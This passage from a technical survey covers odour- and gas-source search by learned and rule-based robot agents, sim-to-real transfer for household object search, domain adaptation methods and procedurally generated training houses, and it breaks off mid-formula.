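Singh and colleagues looked in the network's activity for information that the current readings do not contain. They found four quantities:

- the agent's heading relative to the ground
- the time since it last smelled the odour
- a running average of the concentration over about 0.3 seconds
- a running average of how often it met the odour over about 1.9 seconds

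The network's activity tracked the average concentration closely (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect linear fit) and the frequency of encounters less closely (R² = 0.59).

To test whether these quantities matter for behaviour, Singh and colleagues trained a separate program to predict which of six kinds of movement the agent would make next. The program was right 49–74% of the time, depending on the agent, when given only the current readings, and 67–84% of the time when also given the four remembered quantities. The time since the last odour was always one of the two most useful inputs. This is evidence that the agents use what they remember, though changing the memory directly and checking whether the behaviour changed would be a stronger test.

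The way the agents search also varies with the time since they last met odour. While they meet odour at least every half-second, they head for the source or skim along the edge of the plume. After about half a second without odour, they make wide sweeps, mostly across the wind. After a second or more, they spiral or swing from side to side until they find the plume again.

Most of the network's memory is short. A pattern of activity that shrinks by a factor λ at each step falls to 37% of its strength after

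τ = 1 / |ln λ|

steps. A λ of 0.92 gives 12 steps, or about half a second, and a λ of 0.99 gives 100 steps, or four seconds. Most patterns faded within 12 steps, but the slowest one in each agent took between 57 and 117 steps, or 2.3 to 4.7 seconds. That is similar to the three seconds between wind changes in training.

Longer memory helps when the wind switches direction because the plume bends. At 0.5 metres per second, odour takes 16 seconds to travel eight metres, and the wind turns about five times in that time, so the plume consists of segments about 1.5 metres long, each formed under a different wind. The current wind lines up only with the newest segment, next to the source. All five agents learned to follow the plume instead of the wind. After a single 45° turn, they flew along the old line of odour, at about 45° to the upwind direction.

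None of the four remembered quantities is the context itself. The agents may cope with switching wind by responding quickly when they lose the plume, without estimating how often the wind switches.

### How long to remember the wind

A much simpler learner can also work. In *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026) replaced the network with a table. The agent's state is a single number, the time since it last detected the odour. For each value, the table holds the estimated worth of four moves: upwind, downwind, and left or right across the wind. The agent works out which way is upwind from a weighted average of its own wind measurements, in which a measurement taken k steps ago has

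e^(−k/τ_w)

times the weight of the newest one. If the memory time τ_w is 5, a measurement from 20 steps ago has 2% of the newest one's weight. If τ_w is 100, it has 82%.

Piro and colleagues trained the agent with different memory times in detailed simulations of turbulent flow. In a mild wind, whose average speed equalled the typical strength of its gusts, the agent found the source in about 90% of searches whatever its memory time. A searcher following a standard rule, flying upwind after a detection and sweeping across the wind after losing the odour, succeeded in 50–70%. With gusts but no average wind, the best memory time was about 5. With the longest memories, the agent did worse than a searcher that flew in an expanding spiral.

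A simplified calculation shows why the two cases differ. Suppose successive gusts are independent and as strong as the average wind. Averaging 25 of them reduces the random part to a fifth of the average wind, which typically puts the estimate within about 11° of the true direction. With no average wind, averaging gives only a small vector in a random direction. The current gust is still informative while it lasts, because it carries the nearby odour. The best memory is then long enough to smooth out brief fluctuations but short enough to follow each gust. In the simulation, detections at a fixed point stayed correlated for about seven steps, close to the best memory time.

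In the mild wind, the agent did equally well with a short or a long memory because it learned a different search for each. With a long memory, it made broad sweeps across the wind and sometimes dropped back downwind. With a short one, its wind estimate fluctuated so much that its sideways moves became a random walk, which also covered the area. When Piro and colleagues changed the memory time after training, small changes hurt performance little, and switching between the shortest and the longest hurt it most. An engineer who adjusts the wind filter on a finished robot may therefore have to retrain the policy.

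Policies trained in the mild wind also worked without loss in a wind with twice the average speed. When policies were trained in the faster wind and tested in the mild one, those with long memories did much worse. This fits the earlier suggestion that it is safer to prepare for more turbulence than expected. But the agent cannot choose its own memory time, so someone has to know whether there will be an average wind. Piro and colleagues leave learning the memory time during the search to future work.

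A wind that reverses causes a different problem. Suppose a searcher is three metres east of a leak while the wind blows east. Upwind is west, towards the leak. If the wind now reverses, upwind becomes east, but the odour released earlier is still all around the searcher. If it follows the usual rule of going upwind when it smells the odour, it walks away from the leak. In general, upwind is on the source's side only if

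u · (x − s) > 0

where u is the wind, x is the searcher's position and s is the source's position.

Shen and Shigaki (2026), in *A wind memory for odour source search in reversing wind*, confirmed that this happens to a real sensor. They walked a four-legged robot between two banks of fans that took turns blowing, and measured the cosine of the angle between the sensed upwind direction and the direction of the source. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and −1 when they are opposite. It averaged 0.88 in steady wind and −0.27 between 10 and 20 seconds after a reversal.

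Their remedy is a hand-designed rule. When the searcher first smells the odour, it stores the upwind direction. If the upwind direction later differs from the stored one by more than 90°, the searcher steers by the stored one instead. It discards the stored direction after two seconds without odour.

In 60 randomly generated reversing winds, this rule raised the success rate of a silkmoth-inspired searcher from 50.6% to 61.4% and that of four other searchers by 6 to 10 points. A plain spiral searcher still did better than the improved moth searcher, succeeding 75% of the time. In steady wind, the rule lowered the moth searcher's success rate from 98% to 93%. In one test where the wind reversed every 2.5 seconds, success fell by 39 points. The stored direction was on the source's side only 37% of the time that the rule used it, while the current wind direction would have been right 58% of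 the time.

Shen and Shigaki also tried giving the searcher the wind reading from a fixed time earlier. For the moth model, the best delay was two seconds with an accurate wind sensor and a quarter of a second with a noisier one. At this scale, the best delay worked about as well as the stored direction. In a simulation scaled up to the size of the robot, the stored direction beat the best delay by 5.8 points for the moth model and 9.1 for the spiral searcher. The best memory length therefore depends on the sensor and search method as well as the wind. Averaging the wind succeeded only 17% of the time in these reversing winds, even after tuning.

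How well a search strategy works also depends on how quickly the searcher can turn. A method that relies on quick sideways sweeps found the source in only 2% of searches at the robot's slow turning speed. *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to understand Odor Plume Tracking* reports a similar dependence in simulated walking and flying agents. The walkers, which turn slowly, learned to pause and search nearby after losing the plume, while the flyers learned broad sweeping turns.

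The robot never ran the rule, so all the evidence that the rule helps comes from simulation. Still, tests of learned agents leave out the problem it addresses. When Singh and colleagues trained their agents, the wind never turned more than 60° at once, and Shen and Shigaki recommend adding reversing winds to the benchmarks used to train and score search policies.

### Locating a gas leak indoors

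In a building, walls and furniture deflect the air, so the wind measured at the robot may be little help in predicting the wind in the next room. Engineers can calculate the airflow with computational fluid dynamics, but this is too slow to repeat during a search. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Probabilistic Indoor Gas Source Localization via Physical Dependency-Guided Sequential Inference*, do the calculations in advance and train a neural network on the results.

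Their method, DGSE-S, receives a map of the building and the wind and gas readings that the robot has collected so far. A simpler version goes straight from these inputs to a probability for each possible source position. DGSE-S takes three steps. It first estimates the wind throughout the building, then the gas concentration given that wind, and finally the source position given both. If z stands for the readings and the map, this corresponds to

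p(w, c, s | z) = p(w | z) · p(c | w, z) · p(s | w, c, z)

where w is the wind field, c the concentration field and s the source position. This equation is true of any three quantities. The potential benefit lies in training, where the network can learn each link separately and does not have to discover from sparse readings that wind carries gas. The robot then uses the uncertainty in all three estimates to decide where to measure next. The network is fast enough to run on a small graphics processor on board, whereas repeated simulation of gas for many possible sources can take several seconds per update. In simulations, DGSE-S located sources better than earlier indoor methods did, and trials with a real robot showed that it can run during a search.

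In *Mapping the Wind to Find the Source*, Jin, Wiedemann and colleagues (2026) use a robot that measures the wind as it drives, instead of training on a set of buildings. The robot builds a wind map by giving nearby measurements more weight than distant ones. For each possible source position, it solves an advection–diffusion equation like the one in the previous section, but with a wind that varies from place to place. It then compares the predicted gas pattern with its readings and updates its belief about where the source is.

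Early in the search, the wind map is reliable only near the robot's route, so predictions that depend on the rest of the map may be badly wrong. Jin and colleagues therefore let the method tolerate larger mismatches between prediction and reading where the robot has measured little wind. Suppose the prediction for the true source is off by 0.6 units, while the prediction for a false one is exactly right. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, a single reading favours the false source by 90 to 1. With a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratio is only 1.6 to 1, which later readings can easily reverse. Without this tolerance, the robot could rule out the true source early and never go near it, much like the searchers with a wrong wind model in the previous section.

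The learned and the physics-based searchers differ in how much they need to know in advance.

| System | Measures | Infers or remembers | Assumes fixed or known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Odour and wind at the agent | Heading, time since last odour, recent averages | Plumes resemble those in training |
| Piro and colleagues | Odour detections and wind at the agent | Average wind direction, time since last detection | Memory time suits the wind |
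| Shen and Shigaki | Odour detections, wind and heading | Upwind direction at first contact | Threshold of 90°, limit of two seconds |
| Kim and colleagues | Gas and wind along the robot's route | Wind, gas and source position throughout the building | Map of the building, one source, steady gas pattern |
| Jin and colleagues | Gas and wind along the robot's route | Wind map and source position | One source, nearly steady wind and gas |

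Jin and colleagues' method does not need to know where air enters and leaves the building. It can also work without a map of the obstacles, although they used one in their experiments to avoid collisions. They tested it in detailed simulations and in real rooms, and found that the added physics made it more reliable in complex airflow. However, it has to learn the wind in every building from scratch. DGSE-S can fill in unvisited rooms from what it learned in training, but this helps only if the new building resembles the training buildings.

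Both indoor methods combine readings from different times as if the air had not changed. A ventilation system that switches direction would make some of those readings misleading. Storing an old wind direction would not necessarily help. In Shen and Shigaki's simulated house with switching ventilation, the current wind was the better guide, and their rule lowered the success rate by up to eight percentage points. They know of no measurements of how often indoor airflow reverses.

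### The same success rate by a longer route

A searcher can keep its success rate in a new building and still become less efficient. Suppose a robot finds every leak in both its training buildings and some new ones, but its path averages 2 times the shortest possible length in the training buildings and 3.5 times in the new ones. The generalisation gap in success rate is zero, but for a leak ten metres away, the robot drives an average of 35 metres in a new building instead of 20.

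This can happen because a robot can correct its mistakes by taking more measurements. In an unfamiliar building, a network such as DGSE-S may start with worse estimates of the wind and the gas, which would send the robot to places without a leak. The readings it collects there make a leak in those places less probable, and the belief shifts towards other locations. Infotaxis showed the same pattern in the previous section, where a wrong wind model more than doubled its excess search time but caused almost no failures.

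Researchers set the limit that decides whether a longer route counts as a failure. Suppose half of the searches take twice the shortest path and the other half take five times the shortest path. The same policy succeeds in every search if the battery lasts for six times the shortest path, but in only half of them if it lasts for four times. A success rate of 100% in a new building is therefore reassuring only if the test had a limit as strict as the real one, such as the time before the gas reaches a dangerous level.

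## Finding objects in real homes after training in simulation

A household robot looking for a couch works from camera images, whereas a gas-sensing robot reads only a few numbers at a time. A simulated living room never looks quite like a real one, so moving from the simulator to a home changes what the robot sees much more than what its actions do. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters by running three kinds of policy on the same wheeled robot in six homes that were new to all of them. *Science Robotics* published the study in 2023.

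In each search, the robot looked for one of six types of object: a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At every step it received a colour image, a depth image (the distance to each point in view) and its own position. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30° or stop. A search succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right type of object after at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. The hidden context was the layout and appearance of the home.

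### Three ways to search for a couch

The *end-to-end* policy is a neural network that turns images directly into actions. It receives a colour image, a depth image and a *segmented* image, in which another network has labelled each pixel with a type of object. A recurrent layer gives the policy a memory. The policy first learned to imitate 80,000 human demonstrations in a simulator, and some versions then continued with reinforcement learning.

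The *classical* policy builds a map and heads for the nearest boundary between explored and unexplored space, whatever the target is. Once the target appears on the map, a planner computes a path to it.

The *modular* policy uses the same map and planner, but a trained network chooses where to explore. The program builds this semantic map by labelling pixels with a segmentation network trained on ordinary photographs, then using the depth image to give each labelled pixel a position in space. It uses the robot's position to place these points in a common frame and flattens them into a floor plan with five-centimetre cells. The plan has one layer for each type of object and four more for obstacles, explored space, and the robot's present and past positions. The map serves as the policy's memory, like the signal map in LoRaCompass.

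The exploration network takes this map as input and picks a new destination every 25 steps. It was trained in simulated homes with a reward for getting closer to the target, so it could learn regularities such as which objects tend to be near a bed. In one search that Gervet and colleagues describe, the modular policy went straight to the bedroom and reached the bed in 98 steps. The classical policy took 152, with detours through the kitchen and the entrance hall.

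### Results in the six homes

| Policy | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | 77% | 23% (14 of 60) |
| Classical | 78% | 80% (48 of 60) |
| Modular | 81% | 90% (54 of 60) |

Sixty searches are enough to show that the end-to-end policy failed to transfer. The 95% confidence interval for its real success rate is about 14% to 35%. The interval for the modular policy is 80% to 95%, which includes its simulated score of 81%, so the rise to 90% in real homes could be due to chance.

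The modular policy's lead over the classical one is also uncertain. Both attempted the same 60 searches, and in ten of them one policy succeeded where the other failed. The modular policy succeeded in eight of those ten. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

The fall from 77% to 23% is between two different versions of the end-to-end policy. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and tried each in ten searches in one real home, then tested the best one in all six homes.

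| Version | Simulated camera | Segmentation trained on | Policy training | Simulation | One real home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benchmark's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 77% | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | Robot's | Simulated images | Imitation, then reinforcement | 71% | 0 of 10 |
| 3 | Robot's | Real photographs | Imitation, then reinforcement | 61% | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | Robot's | Real photographs | Imitation only | 48% | 3 of 10 |

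Version 1 scored 77% in simulation, but version 4 searched the six real homes. Version 4's success rate fell from 48% in simulation to 23% in those homes. That is a loss of 25 points, not the 54 points obtained by subtracting version 4's real-world score from version 1's simulation score. Version 1 found nothing in the real home. The versions ranked in the opposite order in simulation and in reality, so an engineer who relied on the simulator would have chosen one of the worst versions.

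The modular policy's 81% success rate in simulation includes 157 of 1,093 searches in which the robot reached a suitable object that the simulator's data had failed to label. Counting these as failures lowers the rate to 67%. The simulator also allowed 500 steps, so the real test had a stricter time limit.

### Why the map transferred and the images did not

Gervet and colleagues tested the segmentation networks separately, using a standard accuracy score between 0 and 1. A network trained on simulated images scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones, while one trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A policy that chooses up to 200 actions from such images has little chance of finding a bed if the network trained in simulation can't recognise one in a single photograph.

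The exploration network never receives these pixels. If φ is the procedure that turns observations o into a map, then for the same arrangement of rooms and furniture s,

p_sim(o | s) ≠ p_real(o | s), but p_sim(φ(o) | s) ≈ p_real(φ(o) | s).

A couch occupies the same cells of the map whether its image came from a camera or a graphics program, as long as the segmentation works. An engineer can also replace the camera or the segmentation network without retraining the exploration network, whereas the end-to-end policy has to be retrained.

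This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other differences between the policies. The modular policy also has a planner, a lasting map and different training data, and its learned part makes one decision for every 25 the end-to-end policy makes. The end-to-end policy often returned to places it had already searched, which could come from poor memory as well as from unfamiliar images. A more direct test would replace the colour images in the end-to-end policy with segmented ones and change nothing else. Gervet and colleagues say they did not try this.

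The semantic map also depends on the depth sensor. Five of the modular policy's six failures came from depth errors. For example, noise closed off a doorway on the map, and a mirror produced a second bed. In simulation, where depth was perfect, most failures came from segmentation errors and flaws in the scanned homes, so they were a poor guide to what engineers needed to fix.

### A Spot robot on a university floor

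In a more recent test, described in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) used Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, to run 66 searches for 11 types of object on one floor of a university building. Their system is also modular, but its vision models can look for any object named in words, without a fixed list. The system estimates which rooms each detected object tends to occur in and explores towards objects whose likely rooms match those of the target. For example, when the robot is looking for a fridge, it favours directions where it has detected objects that suggest a kitchen.

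The robot succeeded in 45.5% of searches in the real trials, compared with 53.9% in simulated homes. It found 75% of large objects such as fridges and printers, 29% of medium ones and 28% of small ones. The simulation included no small objects. Excluding them from the real trials raises the success rate to 25 out of 48, or 52%, which is close to the simulated rate. The objects and the type of building still differed, so the similarity may be partly a coincidence.

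In 15 of the 36 failures, the robot stopped at the wrong object, and in 14 it ran out of time. Chua and colleagues had lowered the detector's confidence threshold because motion blur made it miss even large bins, and this may have added to the false detections. About half of the searchable space was a laboratory full of chairs and tables, which reveal little about the type of room. The robot never found the whiteboard marker, which could be almost anywhere.

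Depth sensing was again a weak point, because the camera could measure only three metres reliably, compared with five in the simulator, and it did not detect glass walls. In two searches the planner drew a path through a glass wall, the robot's collision detection did not react, and an operator had to stop the robot. These two incidents and five entries into off-limits areas all occurred in searches from one of the two starting points, where the success rate was 33%, compared with 58% from the other. Because the test covered only one floor and two starting points, the overall success rate could easily be different in another building.

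A whiteboard marker in a laboratory is a much harder target than a couch in a home, so the lower success rate does not mean that robots have got worse since 2022.

### Aligning features with a domain classifier

A semantic map works because its designers knew which differences to remove. Domain adaptation is an attempt to learn this from data. It usually uses plenty of labelled data from the *source* domain, here the simulator, and unlabelled data from the *target* domain, here the real world.

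Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three networks together. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers, a label predictor performs the task from these features, and a domain classifier tries to tell whether they came from the source or the target. If θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the parameters of the three networks, the objective is

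E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · [L_d,source(θ_f, θ_d) + L_d,target(θ_f, θ_d)].

L_y is the average error of the label predictor on source data, and the L_d terms are the average errors of the domain classifier. Training adjusts the parameters of the extractor and the predictor to reduce E, and those of the classifier to increase it. The classifier therefore gets better at separating the domains, while the extractor gets better at removing the information that distinguishes them. The weight λ sets how much removing this information counts relative to the task. For a navigation policy, an imitation or reinforcement learning loss can replace L_y.

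Ganin and colleagues place a "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the classifier. It passes the features through unchanged but multiplies the training signal by −1 on the way back, so the extractor is trained to make the domains harder to tell apart.

The method rests on a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues. If we leave out terms that shrink as the data grow, it states that

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains + β.

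Engineers can estimate the distance between the two domains as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell them apart. An error rate of 5% gives a distance of 1.8, and an error rate of 45% gives 0.2. Adversarial training reduces the first two terms of the bound. It neither measures nor controls the third term, β, which is at least the smallest combined error that any single predictor can achieve on both domains.

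### Translating real images into simulated ones

Another approach changes the images and leaves the policy alone. A CycleGAN learns to translate between two collections of images without needing matching pairs. Let x be a simulated image and y a real one. One network, G, makes simulated images look real, and another, F, makes real images look simulated. A discriminator D tries to tell real images from G's output, using the objective

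L_GAN = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))],

where E stands for the average over images. D tries to make this large and G tries to make it small. A second discriminator does the same for F. To stop the networks from producing convincing images of some other room, training also penalises the cycle loss

L_cyc = E[d(F(G(x)), x)] + E[d(G(F(y)), y)],

where d measures the difference between two images. An image translated there and back should come out as it went in. *RL-CycleGAN* (2020) warns that the translation may still alter the scene, and combines the CycleGAN with the network that learns the robot's task. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Visual Navigation* (2020) similarly requires translated images to be consistent with the features that the navigation policy uses, and compares this with using the raw images in 18 real trials.

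*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Truong, Chernova and Batra, 2020) corrects both the images and the robot's movements. The task is PointGoal navigation, in which the robot knows the coordinates of its goal and has to reach it without a map. This is easier than a search, but the robot still has to recognise obstacles and free space.

Their method has four steps:

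1. Train a policy in the simulator, then run it in both domains to collect images and, in the target, a record of how the robot actually moved.
2. Train a CycleGAN to make target images look simulated.
3. Train a small network to predict the robot's true change in position and heading after each action. Add it to the simulator, which then moves the robot to the predicted place instead of the ideal one.
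4. Continue training the policy in the corrected simulator, and deploy it with the image translator in front of the camera.

The two corrections run in opposite directions for practical reasons. If the robot gets a new camera, the engineer only has to retrain the translator. The engineer has to correct movements in the simulator because a program can place a simulated robot anywhere, which nobody can do with a real robot after every step.

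COVID-19 restrictions prevented real navigation trials, so the main experiment replaced the real world with a second simulator that had noise added to its images and movements. The unadapted policy succeeded in every trial without noise. The table shows its success rates with both kinds of noise at three noise settings, with 150 runs per setting.

| Image noise | No adaptation | Images only | Movements only | Both | Trained further in the target |
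|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32% | 78% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Speckle | 8% | 68% | 3% | 99% | 100% |
| Poisson | 14% | 63% | 25% | 99% | 100% |

Correcting only the movements does not help a robot that cannot interpret its images. With both movements and images corrected, 5,000 steps of target data came close to the result of a million steps of further training in the target.

Truong and colleagues also compared efficiency using SPL, a score that is zero for a failure and otherwise the shortest path length divided by the length of the robot's path, up to a maximum of 1. Further training alone needed 36, 117 and 32 times as much target data to reach the same SPL in the three settings. They estimate that a real robot would take seven hours to collect 5,000 steps, and 836 hours to collect the 585,000 steps needed in the setting with the 117-fold difference.

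An adapted policy can become too specialised. When Truong and colleagues ran the policy adapted to Gaussian noise without any noise, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 100% for the original policy. They think small random movements had been freeing the robot whenever it got stuck on an obstacle.

Pixel noise is also a much simpler difference than the one between simulated images and photographs of a real kitchen. For real photographs of the laboratory, Truong and colleagues report only a measure of their distance from simulated images, which translation reduced from 101 to 83. The images became somewhat more alike, but this distance does not measure how often a robot would reach its goal.

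### Updating the policy while it works

Both methods described so far need a collection of target images before deployment. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen, Jangir and colleagues, 2020) instead adjusts the feature extractor during the task. The robot receives no reward after deployment, so the method adds a second task that supplies its own correct answers.

In *inverse dynamics prediction*, a network looks at the images before and after an action and guesses what the action was. In *rotation prediction*, the program turns an image by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°, and the network guesses which. During training, the system minimises

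J(θ_a, θ_e) + α · L(θ_s, θ_e).

J is the reinforcement learning loss and L is the error on the second task. Both tasks use the same feature extractor, θ_e, but have separate output networks, θ_a and θ_s. During deployment J is unavailable, so after each action the program takes one step to reduce L:

θ_e ← θ_e − ∇L(θ_s, θ_e)

It updates θ_s in the same way and leaves θ_a, which chooses the actions, unchanged.

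A one-dimensional example shows what this can and cannot correct. A robot's camera reports its position x, the feature is w · x with w = 1, and the second network uses the change in the feature as its guess of how far the robot moved. If a new camera doubles every reading, the guess after a move of 1 is 2. Reducing the error brings w down to 0.5, and the feature again equals the true position. If the new camera instead adds 3 to every reading, the differences between readings stay the same. The guess is still correct, so w stays at 1 and the policy receives a position that is 3 units too high.

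Hansen and colleagues report better generalisation in 31 of 36 test environments. They also tested a policy trained in simulation to push a cube with a real robot arm. Updating the policy raised the success rate from 64% to 88% on a patterned tablecloth that also increased friction, and from 72% to 84% under moving disco lights. Each condition had 25 runs, so the gains are six and three additional successes.

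In the test closest to a search, the agent had to find and collect objects in a simulated maze. The table gives average scores after one part of the maze's appearance changed. An agent that moved at random scored about −880.

| Changed part | No second task | Rotation, fixed | Rotation, updated | Inverse dynamics, fixed | Inverse dynamics, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | −380 | −206 | −74 | −302 | −428 |
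| Floor | −320 | −294 | −209 | −47 | −530 |
| Ceiling | −171 | 128 | 281 | 166 | −508 |
| Lights | −30 | −84 | 312 | 239 | −460 |

Updating with rotation prediction helped in all four cases, and updating with inverse dynamics made the agent worse in all four. On the robot arm, inverse dynamics had been the task that worked. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the second task must rely on the same features as the main one, and that recognising rotated images requires understanding the scene. They leave the choice of task to the engineer, which is risky because the agent gets no reward in deployment that would reveal whether the updates are doing harm.

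Whether this counts as zero-shot generalisation depends on how one defines the term. The program changes the policy's weights, as retraining does, but it uses only observations and actions from the current episode, so the weights act as a form of memory.

### When alignment pairs the wrong states

Aligned features can have the same distribution in both domains and still correspond to different labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example on a number line in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 above it. A rule that labels inputs between −½ and 1½ as 1 and all others as 0 is always correct in both domains.

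Now let the feature extractor add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. In the source, however, the correct label is 1 for features above ½, and in the target it is 1 for features *below* ½. Any rule is therefore wrong for each feature in exactly one of the two domains, and

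source error + target error = 1.

A predictor that makes no mistakes in the source is wrong every time in the target. In the earlier bound, alignment has reduced the distance to zero but raised β from 0 to 1.

The beacon has the same problem even before alignment. Half of the readings are strong in both context A and context B, so the overall distributions of readings match. Going left on a strong reading fails 20% of the time in A and 80% of the time in B, so the two failure rates again add up to 1.

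A translator that mirrored every image would cause a similar error for a navigating robot. Mirrored photographs of homes still look realistic, and mirroring twice restores the original, so neither the discriminator nor the cycle loss would penalise it. But the robot would turn right for every door on its left. Inverse dynamics prediction could detect this error because the image would shift the wrong way whenever the robot turned.

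Alignment also causes errors when some situations are more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose a door is visible in 50% of simulated images but only 20% of real ones. A predictor that is perfect in simulation reports a door in half the simulated images. If the features are perfectly aligned, it also reports one in half the real images, so it is wrong in at least 30% of them. Zhao and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods that align features in this way are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ between domains. *DIRL* (2020), which presents a method for moving from simulation to reality, calls the same two failures "cross label matching" and "label shift".

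A searching robot is especially likely to face the second problem, because its own behaviour affects what it sees. A policy that works in the simulator will collect many images of open doorways there, but if it gets stuck in a real home, it may collect mostly images of the same wall.

### Building features from matching states

A simulator can avoid wrong pairings because it can show the same state in several styles. Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning*, replayed the same robot routes through scenes that had the same geometry but looked different. They then trained a feature extractor to give matching views similar features and other views different ones. For a view i and its match j, the loss is

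L = −log [ exp(s_ij / τ_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik / τ_ik) ].

Here s measures the similarity of two views' features, and the sum runs over the other views in the batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss pushes two views apart. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues set it using privileged information from LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances to surrounding surfaces. For non-matching views, τ ranges from 0.1 when their laser scans are as different as possible to 10 when the scans are identical. If two views' features have a similarity of 0.8, the pair adds e⁸, or about 2,981, to the sum when τ is 0.1, but only about 1.08 when τ is 10. The loss therefore strongly penalises similar features for places with different obstacles but barely penalises them for places with the same shape.

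After this stage, the extractor stayed fixed while a policy learned PointGoal navigation in a single simulated photo studio. In unseen simulated scenes, the policy succeeded in 68.7% of indoor and 60.9% of outdoor episodes. The success rates were 50.1% and 47.3% with features from SimCLR, a standard method of the same family, and 38.4% and 14.2% with features from DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model.

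The laser sensor contributed less than one would expect from the title. The LiDAR-based temperatures raised average success on the harder tests from 59.9% to 63.6%, while training the policy in a different scene from the feature extractor had already added 9.7 points. Domain randomisation during policy training lowered success from 63.6% to 54.3%. The randomised scenes all had plain floors, and Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues think the policy came to rely on them and so did worse on patterned floors.

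Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues also tested the policy on a real wheeled robot with an ordinary camera and no further training, which they call a proof of concept. The robot reached the goal in three of five indoor trials and two of five outdoor trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the combined success rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Most failures were collisions with kinds of obstacle that were not in the training, such as a small kerb.

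Qi and Zhang (2026), in *Difference-Based Relational Learning*, come close to the test that Gervet and colleagues did not run. Their policy chooses each action without a map or a planner, but it receives the output of an object detector instead of raw pixels. For each object in view, it gets the object's position and size in the image and a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the object's name. It subtracts these from the same description of the target, averages the differences over all the objects, and keeps the result for the current and previous images.

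Qi and Zhang ran 39 trials in an office, a bedroom and a living room, testing this policy and two earlier ones that also use detected objects.

| Policy | Simulation, new types of target | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|
| MJOLNIR | 20.7% | 20.5% |
| TDANet | 62.5% | 53.8% |
| Qi and Zhang | 71.9% | 64.1% |

The simulated and real tests used different rooms and objects, so the comparison is rough. Still, none of the three policies lost more than nine points, while Gervet and colleagues' end-to-end policy lost at least 25. This supports their view that raw images were a large part of the problem and that a policy can transfer without a map.

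Detecting objects is not enough for the policy to search well. When Qi and Zhang removed both the differences and the memory of the previous image, the policy succeeded in only 7.7% of the real trials. With the differences alone it reached 51.3%, and with the memory alone 18%. The memory helps because the real camera has a narrow view, so a promising object can drop out of sight when the robot turns. Keeping more images made the policy worse. With ten, its success rate in simulation fell from 71.9% to 54.1%.

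## Training on thousands of generated houses

Unlike the adaptation methods in the previous section, domain randomisation needs no images or movements from the real home. The policy trains in so many different simulated homes that a real one should be just another variation. This takes far more homes than people can scan or design by hand, so Deitke, VanderBilt and colleagues (2022), in *ProcTHOR*, used a program to generate furnished houses. A workstation with four graphics processors produced 10,000 of them in an hour, ten times as many as in the largest collection of scans they used for comparison.

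### How ProcTHOR builds a house

The program starts from one of 16 room specifications, such as a bedroom connected to a bathroom, plus a kitchen and a living room. It draws a rectangle of random size, cuts pieces out of the corners and divides the remaining area into rooms. After adding doors and lights, it places furniture on the floor, then windows and pictures on the walls, and finally small objects on tables and counters.

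Every type of object has a weight from 0 to 3 for each type of room. A bed has a weight of 3 in a bedroom, so it nearly always appears there, while a fridge has a weight of 0 in a bathroom. Some objects come in groups, such as a dining table with four chairs. Finally, the program checks that a robot can reach every room, and generates a new house if the robot can't.

| | What varies | What stays fixed |
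|---|---|---|
| Layout | Outline, size, doors, one to ten rooms | One floor, 16 room specifications |
| Objects | Choice among 1,633 models, positions | Which rooms an object may be in |
| Materials | Paint, wall textures, floors, surfaces of objects | An object only gets materials that suit its type |
| Lighting | Colour, brightness, time of day | A lamp near the ceiling in the middle of each room |

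The house generator does not vary the camera, because the camera is part of the robot. Two later projects that trained on ProcTHOR houses also made random changes to the camera images during training. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) trained a policy to imitate a planner that knows the shortest path to the target. The project generated about 200,000 houses with some 41,000 object models. *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning in up to 150,000 houses and trained a separate policy for each of two robots.

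Deitke and colleagues deliberately kept object positions realistic. They argue that the search would be much harder if a toilet could be anywhere. An agent that has learned that toilets are in bathrooms can skip the kitchen in almost any real home. The generator should therefore vary details that are irrelevant to the search, such as wall colour, and preserve the regularities that help the agent search.

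### What the training average guarantees

Domain randomisation maximises the expected return over a training distribution p of contexts:

J_p(π) = Σ_c p(c) · V(π, c)

As before, V(π, c) is the expected return of policy π in context c. The formula is the same as for the contextual POMDP, but here the designer chooses p. The robot will work in homes from some other distribution, q. If returns always lie between 0 and V_max, the same policy's expected return changes by at most

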